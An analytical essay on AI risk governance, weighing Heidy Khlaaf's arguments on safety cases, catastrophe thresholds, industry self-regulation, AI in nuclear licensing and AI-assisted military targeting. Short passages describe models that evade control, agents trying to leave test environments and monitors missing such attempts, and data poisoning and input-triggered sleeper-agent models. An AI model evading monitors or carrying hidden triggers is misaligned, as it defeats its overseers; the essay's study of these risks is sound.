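A bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 sets numerical thresholds for "catastrophe". It would let the American government block a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant (2026) quotes Politico's account of the bill in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. According to Politico, the wording mirrors California law. The thresholds specify how bad an event must be but not how likely, so a 1% chance of 51 deaths and a 90% chance could both count as "a risk". The bill also covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade control, so a diagnostic tool that killed 60 patients in 60 clinics would fall outside it.

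### Safety cases for advanced AI

Researchers who write about safety cases for advanced AI give better answers than the companies' policies do. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask developers to define "catastrophe" concretely by first specifying which outcomes they consider unacceptable. A developer can then argue that a system is unable to cause those outcomes, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause them. For much more powerful systems, they add a fourth argument, that credible AI advisers have vouched for the system.

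The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also promoted safety cases. Goemans and colleagues (2024), some of them from the Institute, published a template in Adelard's CAE notation for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. The template starts with ways an attacker might use the model, turns these into test tasks and links the results to the main claim. This is recognisably the method Khlaaf learned at Adelard, but it covers one kind of harm across many uses, whereas Khlaaf would assess each use separately.

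Habli and colleagues (2025) come from traditional safety engineering. Their "BIG Argument" (for balanced, integrated and grounded) treats the hazards of general-purpose models as part of a wider safety case for a whole system in its context, alongside ethical questions such as privacy and fairness. Khlaaf and West credit it with making general safety arguments easier to verify, but object that it contains no concrete thresholds and leaves "AI advisors" to decide what risk is acceptable. The objection is sound if an AI system chooses the threshold, but less so if the AI only helps check whether another system meets one.

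Bloomfield, Khlaaf's former co-author, is more pessimistic about the models themselves. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and John Rushby explain that classical assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore guard the model with simpler systems, as the Adelard papers proposed. If those guards need machine learning to perceive the world, as in a self-driving car, people must still place some trust in a learned component.

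None of these authors can supply a publicly agreed level of risk tolerance, nor do they claim to. But their work makes it hard to argue that everyone who writes safety cases for advanced AI has misunderstood what a safety case is.

### Mythos and the cyber tests

An argument that a model is unable to cause harm holds only until the model becomes able to. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it presented as too good at hacking for general release, and Khlaaf was among the sceptics. She told The Observer that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing automated security tools and no false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. In The Guardian, she called the announcement strategic and said that the restricted release prevented independent experts from checking the claims.

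The UK AI Security Institute did check them. That same month, Mythos became the first model to take over the Institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The tests had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the results make it unlikely that claims of such abilities were mostly marketing.

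Khlaaf's request for false-positive rates is still reasonable, because the network tests do not measure them. These rates matter most to defenders, who may have to examine every reported flaw, whereas an attacker can try each one and needs only one that works. Khlaaf was also right that most outside experts could not examine Mythos, and Anthropic alone had decided that it was too dangerous to release.

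### Failure rates for harms with no record

SILs suit equipment that engineers can test thousands of times. Nobody can test an AI catastrophe that way, but reactor engineers once faced a similar problem. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) recounts how the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chances of core damage, of a radiation release, and of illness or death among the people exposed. Because there had been few accidents, the study relied on uncertain data about matters such as equipment reliability.

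Solomon and Nelson report that the study's best estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. By the end of 1979, American reactors of the main commercial type had run for about 440 reactor-years, and the core of one, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, had partly melted. If the estimate was correct, the chance of any core melt in that time was about 2%. The industry may have been unlucky, but the study had also left out causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment. The NRC distanced itself from the study in 1979, though the general method remained in use.

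A similar calculation for AI would need a rate for each step towards the harm. Engineers can measure some of these rates, such as how often an agent tries to leave its test environment or how often a monitor misses an attempt. Other steps depend on whether people choose to attack and how they adapt to the defences, so past frequencies are a poor guide. A new model can also make earlier measurements obsolete, as a software update does for a self-driving car.

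Society could still set a limit without any record of the harm. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is about 1% a year, or 100 times Starr's upper limit. An estimate 1,000 times lower would meet the limit but still be 1,000 times Starr's design target. Society lacks a credible way to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

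### Independent oversight

In September 2026, Nature published Khlaaf's article *Why AI companies can't be trusted to self-regulate*. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf argued that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as aviation, banking and other high-risk industries do. Earlier that month, Khlaaf had told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products.

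The article appeared a week after OpenAI said that the biggest AI companies were creating a standards body to test advanced models before release (eNCA, *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount*, 2026). According to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision.

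Comparisons with other industries support Khlaaf's view that inspectors are needed. Özcan finds in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government and third-party bodies repeatedly inspect other high-risk sectors, whereas AI developers mostly make voluntary commitments that nobody is required to check. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues studied nine auditing regimes and recommended that public bodies participate directly in the most safety-critical audits of AI models.

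But industry schemes have also worked. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that industry consortia were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. For example, American nuclear operators set up their own inspection body after Three Mile Island. A government regulator could also shut their plants, so their success is better evidence for combining self-regulation with government regulation than for self-regulation alone. Thomas proposes such a combination for AI, in which the industry writes binding rules under government oversight.

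In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Khlaaf's colleague Boyan Milanov had already dismissed the industry's calls for regulation as attempts to set its own standards. Anthropic's draft bill gives his suspicion some support, because the company chose the definition of catastrophe that would bind it.

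### AI in nuclear licensing

The nuclear comparison gained practical importance when AI companies began looking to reactors to power their data centres. They want another 5 to 50 gigawatts by 2028, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, but a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop. Guerra and Khlaaf criticise three proposed shortcuts: looser safety rules, language models that draft licensing documents, and new reactor designs on unrealistic schedules.

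Microsoft and the reactor maker Westinghouse are among the companies promoting AI for nuclear licensing. Supporters expect engineers to use it to draft permits faster from past applications, then review and refine the results. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that the purpose of licensing is to make people reason about why a plant is safe, and that a small mistake could have catastrophic consequences. An AI-generated safety case could look complete even if nobody had thought through the hazards. This is a strong objection to generating safety cases with AI, but a weaker one to using a model to find old documents or check references.

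The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* goes further, citing language models' factual errors and tendency to overgeneralise scientific conclusions. But about 100 experts who met at Argonne National Laboratory in 2023 expected AI to help the wider nuclear industry analyse larger system models and preserve the knowledge of leading scientists, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI's nuclear opportunity*. Some officials want to use AI for more than paperwork. 404 Media reported on a presentation in which Rian Bahran, an American official, foresaw less than 5% human intervention in a plant's normal operation. Khlaaf called the plans "quite concerning".

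The looser nuclear safety rules pose the hardest problem for Khlaaf's view of who should decide. Regulators have long assumed that any dose of radiation, however small, adds some risk of cancer, and that operators should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the NRC that called both principles into question. Guerra and Khlaaf object that no well-tested alternative exists and that the changes reduce the regulator's independence. But an elected government ordered the changes, and Khlaaf and West hold that elected representatives are entitled to help set the tolerable risk. To reject the new limits, Khlaaf must also require that whoever sets a threshold have evidence for it and leave an independent regulator free to enforce it.

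## Whether AI is fit for military use

A nuclear reactor needs a licence from an outside regulator, but armed forces mostly decide for themselves whether an AI system is good enough to use. Khlaaf and West point out that outsiders can rarely check, because companies keep their models secret and armies classify how they use them. A year before that paper, Khlaaf, West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, wrote *Mind the Gap* (2024) about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They argued that governments had overlooked how these models could help armies find targets, and that the models were too insecure for military systems in any case.

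### Personal data and target lists

In 2024, American policy on dangerous AI focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues objected that this risk was hypothetical, while armies were already using AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). In Gaza, for example, Israel's Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy systems relied on personal data to help choose targets.

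Developers also train commercial models on personal data scraped from the web or bought from brokers. The paper argues that an adversary could use such a model to identify and track people, or could query it to recover the data. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" particular records, but the update can expose the record it was meant to remove.

The controls of the time did not address this. A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Almost no model had exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold when the paper came out, and Khlaaf and colleagues cited work showing that models trained with much less computation could match existing large ones. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

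Biological risk looks less hypothetical than it did then. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins, some of which showed evidence of binding to their targets in laboratory tests. Neither result shows that a novice could make a weapon, which also takes materials and practical skill, but together they make it hard to treat biological risk as a distraction. A government can regulate the use of AI in both biology and targeting.

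The paper is right that policy neglected targeting. Its claim about personal data in commercial models has less support. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that the three Israeli systems are not foundation models, so the evidence from Gaza shows that armies use personal data to choose targets, but not that they get it from commercial models. An army that intercepts phone calls has more recent data than anything a model retains from the web. The more likely danger is that the army gives those calls to a commercial model to translate or analyse, and removing personal data from the model's training data would not prevent that.

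The paper also calls the debate over publishing a model's weights futile because attackers can extract a model through its public interface. But one of the studies it cites, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, is about extracting part of a model, which is much less useful to an attacker than the whole.

### Models that nobody can trace

The second argument depends on traceability, the practice of tracking and documenting everything that goes into a system during development and manufacture. Military and safety-critical systems normally require it. Developers of commercial models cannot provide it, because they train on huge collections of web pages and rely on many workers to label data and rate the model's answers.

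An attacker can compromise a model at several points. Someone who controls web pages that a developer will collect can plant malicious examples in the training data. Raters can degrade a model's performance on particular subjects, deliberately or through carelessness. A "sleeper agent" model behaves normally until a particular input triggers it, so ordinary tests may never reveal the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues add that people debating human control consider the person who approves the model's output but overlook those who shaped the model.

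They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Rathbun, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". By March 2026 the American military was still using Anthropic's Claude in its targeting software against Iran, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). That month the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over the company's refusal to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, not over poisoned data. But a federal appeals court later accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. This is close to Khlaaf's point about depending on a supplier whose work the buyer cannot inspect.

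*Mind the Gap* proposes that governments treat personal information in training data as a national security risk and require traceability for any military AI. It also proposes that limits on exporting citizens' data cover models trained on that data, and that governments face limits on buying data from brokers when they would otherwise need a warrant to get it.

Khlaaf and colleagues' most ambitious proposal is for states to assess whether they can build separate military models without commercial sources, though they have doubts about it. A military model would still make mistakes, and an adversary who could observe its outputs might still extract secret data from it. They leave open whether it would be more accurate than a commercial model. It might well be worse at general language tasks, because commercial models get much of their ability from untraceable web data.

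### Testing for a particular mission

Defence engineers decide whether a system is fit for use through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks that the system meets its specification. Validation checks that it does its job in the intended setting without unacceptable risk. The military also tests a system in war games, simulations and live exercises before deployment, and keeps testing it afterwards.

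Khlaaf and West argue that general benchmarks cannot replace this process, because a score on puzzles or exam questions is not tied to the requirements of any mission. The same detector can also be reliable in one place and nearly useless in another. Suppose, with invented figures, that it recognises 90% of military trucks and wrongly flags 10% of civilian ones. On a test set that is half military, 90% of its alerts are correct. In a town where one truck in 100 is military, only about 8% are correct:

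(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08.

The mix of trucks has changed, but the detector has not. Terrain also affects accuracy. Airwars reports that Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, can fall below 30% accuracy in deserts like western Iraq's, and that snow, foliage and decoys also hinder it.

General tests cannot show that a model is ready for a mission, but a poor score is still a good reason not to use it. Khlaaf and West themselves cite foundation models' poor general performance in Arabic as a reason not to use them on intercepted calls in Gaza.

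### Errors along the kill chain

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to assessing the result of an attack. Khlaaf and West warn that when AI systems feed one another along this chain, their errors accumulate. As an illustration, suppose that five systems in a row are each right 90% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that no system corrects an earlier one. The chance that all five are right is

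0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so about 41% of recommendations contain an error. A human reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty ones lets through errors in about 8% of all cases. One who catches only 10% lets through about 37%.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all five systems fail on the same cases, the chain can be right up to 90% of the time, which is better than calculated. But the reviewer may do much worse than calculated, because someone who checks a recommendation against the same faulty record will miss the same mistake.

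*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the monitoring group Airwars published with the AI Now Institute in July 2026, uses a fictional case to show how this might happen. An army's software flags trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, which the software translates as including the words "launching soon". No human translator is available. The software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man named Christo and rates the likelihood that he is an enemy fighter at seven out of ten, just enough to classify him as one. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes Christo's social media contacts, six calls to enemy personnel and three trips near a base. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the score. A drone then reports people loading crates, and the analyst recommends an urgent strike.

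Anyone who grew up near an army base might have soldiers as friends, call them and drive past the base, so the score may count one fact about Christo several times. The story cannot show how often such errors happen. Airwars says that the technology in it is real, and there are documented problems at each of the report's six stages:

1. Sensor and data: before an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the site had changed but the military's record of it was out of date, according to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.
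2. Surveillance: in Syria in 2019, Maven spotted a vehicle that American observers had missed. Helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm workers going home. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that the military rejected the survivor's claim.
3. Intelligence and identification: a language model used in Gaza confused "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list before someone caught the error, Khlaaf said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026).
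4. Selection: Lavender at one point listed 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas, according to Airwars.
5. Strike: an Israeli algorithm estimated how many civilians an attack might affect from phone connections to nearby masts. Khlaaf and West point out that it missed phones that were off and children who had none.
6. Post-strike assessment: the American military could not say whether AI had helped select a strike that killed a student in Iraq.

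AI's role in the Minab strike remains unclear. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) put the toll at 123 children and reported that a Pentagon investigation blamed both old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting. A month later, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) said the inquiry was unpublished and AI's role unresolved, although Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site. An outdated record could have misled human planners too, but software that turns records into recommendations within seconds leaves them less time to notice that a record is old.

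### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". The military later accepted that it had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi, and sent the family a letter of condolence. Airwars and The Independent, which investigated the case together, said this was apparently the first time the United States had acknowledged killing a civilian in an AI-assisted strike.

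CENTCOM first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. It also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or their estimate of collateral damage, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

The case shows a gap in the military's records. If the military does not log which strikes used AI, it cannot calculate how often AI-assisted strikes kill civilians, compare them with other strikes, or do the continued testing that TEVV requires after deployment. The case does not show that AI caused al-Rawi's death. He was standing beside the car, and the software may have identified it correctly or played no part in choosing it.

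### Whether human approval is a real check

Militaries distinguish decision support systems, which recommend targets for a person to approve, from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without that approval. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that the distinction is "pretty superficial in practice". People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for other evidence, a habit known as automation bias, and the pressure of war makes it worse. It is also often hard to find out why a large language model made a particular recommendation. An Israeli intelligence source quoted by Airwars described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval".

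The planned pace of American targeting supports this concern. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, 20 soldiers using Maven's software did work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the next goal was 1,000 decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In that time, a soldier might reject an obvious mistake but would probably not discover that a building has become a school.

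Still, Khlaaf's example from Gaza shows that human review can work, because someone caught the mistranslation. A reviewer needs time, evidence that does not come from the same software, and the freedom to refuse. The military could test reviewers by inserting known wrong targets into an exercise and counting how many they reject. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) makes a similar argument from law, that the Pentagon should judge AI by how much control people actually have over the whole process rather than by whether a human is "in the loop".

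### The case for speed and precision

Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, says that AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days, while humans "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Joseph Votel, a retired American general, favours using AI to help select targets because it can search far more data than people can, according to Task & Purpose. David Deptula, a retired air force general, told the same outlet that AI should support the kill chain and not control it. *What is the kill chain*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, explains that speed at every stage is a reason for Ukraine, which is fighting a larger army, to invest in AI.

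Supporters also argue that AI could save civilians. Deptula said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days. Engineers at Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software, have demonstrated a program that combines data from several sources to check whether civilians are in or near a building. Human planners make mistakes too, and *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* gives human error and limited attention as reasons to support sailors with AI.

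The evidence for speed is much better than the evidence for precision. A supplier's demonstration doesn't show how a system performs in the field, and a team that handles 100 times as many targets per person could make more mistakes. At 1,000 decisions an hour, even a 1% error rate means ten wrong ones. Teams could instead use the time saved for checking. After Minab, CENTCOM tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The new checks could help if they use fresh images instead of the old records.

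Shabibi, who also worked on the kill chain report, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm after the system reached Somalia in December 2017, and reported that harm increased. This counts against promises of precision but does not show that Maven caused the increase. The number of American strikes that used Maven is still classified, so outsiders cannot separate its effect from changes in how the war was fought.

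### Mathematical discovery and combat

*Mind the Gap* and the 2025 paper by Khlaaf and West both state that deep neural networks "cannot solve tasks outside of their data distribution". Both conclude from this that such systems may fail in war, where soldiers constantly meet situations nobody anticipated.

Taken literally, the claim was shown to be false in 2026. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow (2026) writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the proof was in a form a computer could check. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm for its own refutation with no human input. The models could not have copied these answers from their training data, because nobody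 had found them yet.

Khlaaf could reply that the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, so a new proof still falls within their "data distribution". But if any success counts as inside the distribution, no result could refute the claim, and Khlaaf faults forecasts of extinction for the same reason. A more modest claim, that a system becomes less reliable as conditions differ more from those in its training, is easier to defend. Engineers can test this claim, and Maven's trouble in the desert fits it.

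The mathematical results also reveal little about reliability in combat. A mathematician can let a model fail hundreds of times, because a proof checker rejects the bad attempts. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in only 1% of independent attempts. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

A targeting system that was right 1% of the time would be a disaster. Nothing like a proof checker can confirm whether the man beside a truck is a soldier, and the military cannot take back a strike. The enemy also uses decoys and false messages to deceive the system, a problem that does not arise in proving theorems.
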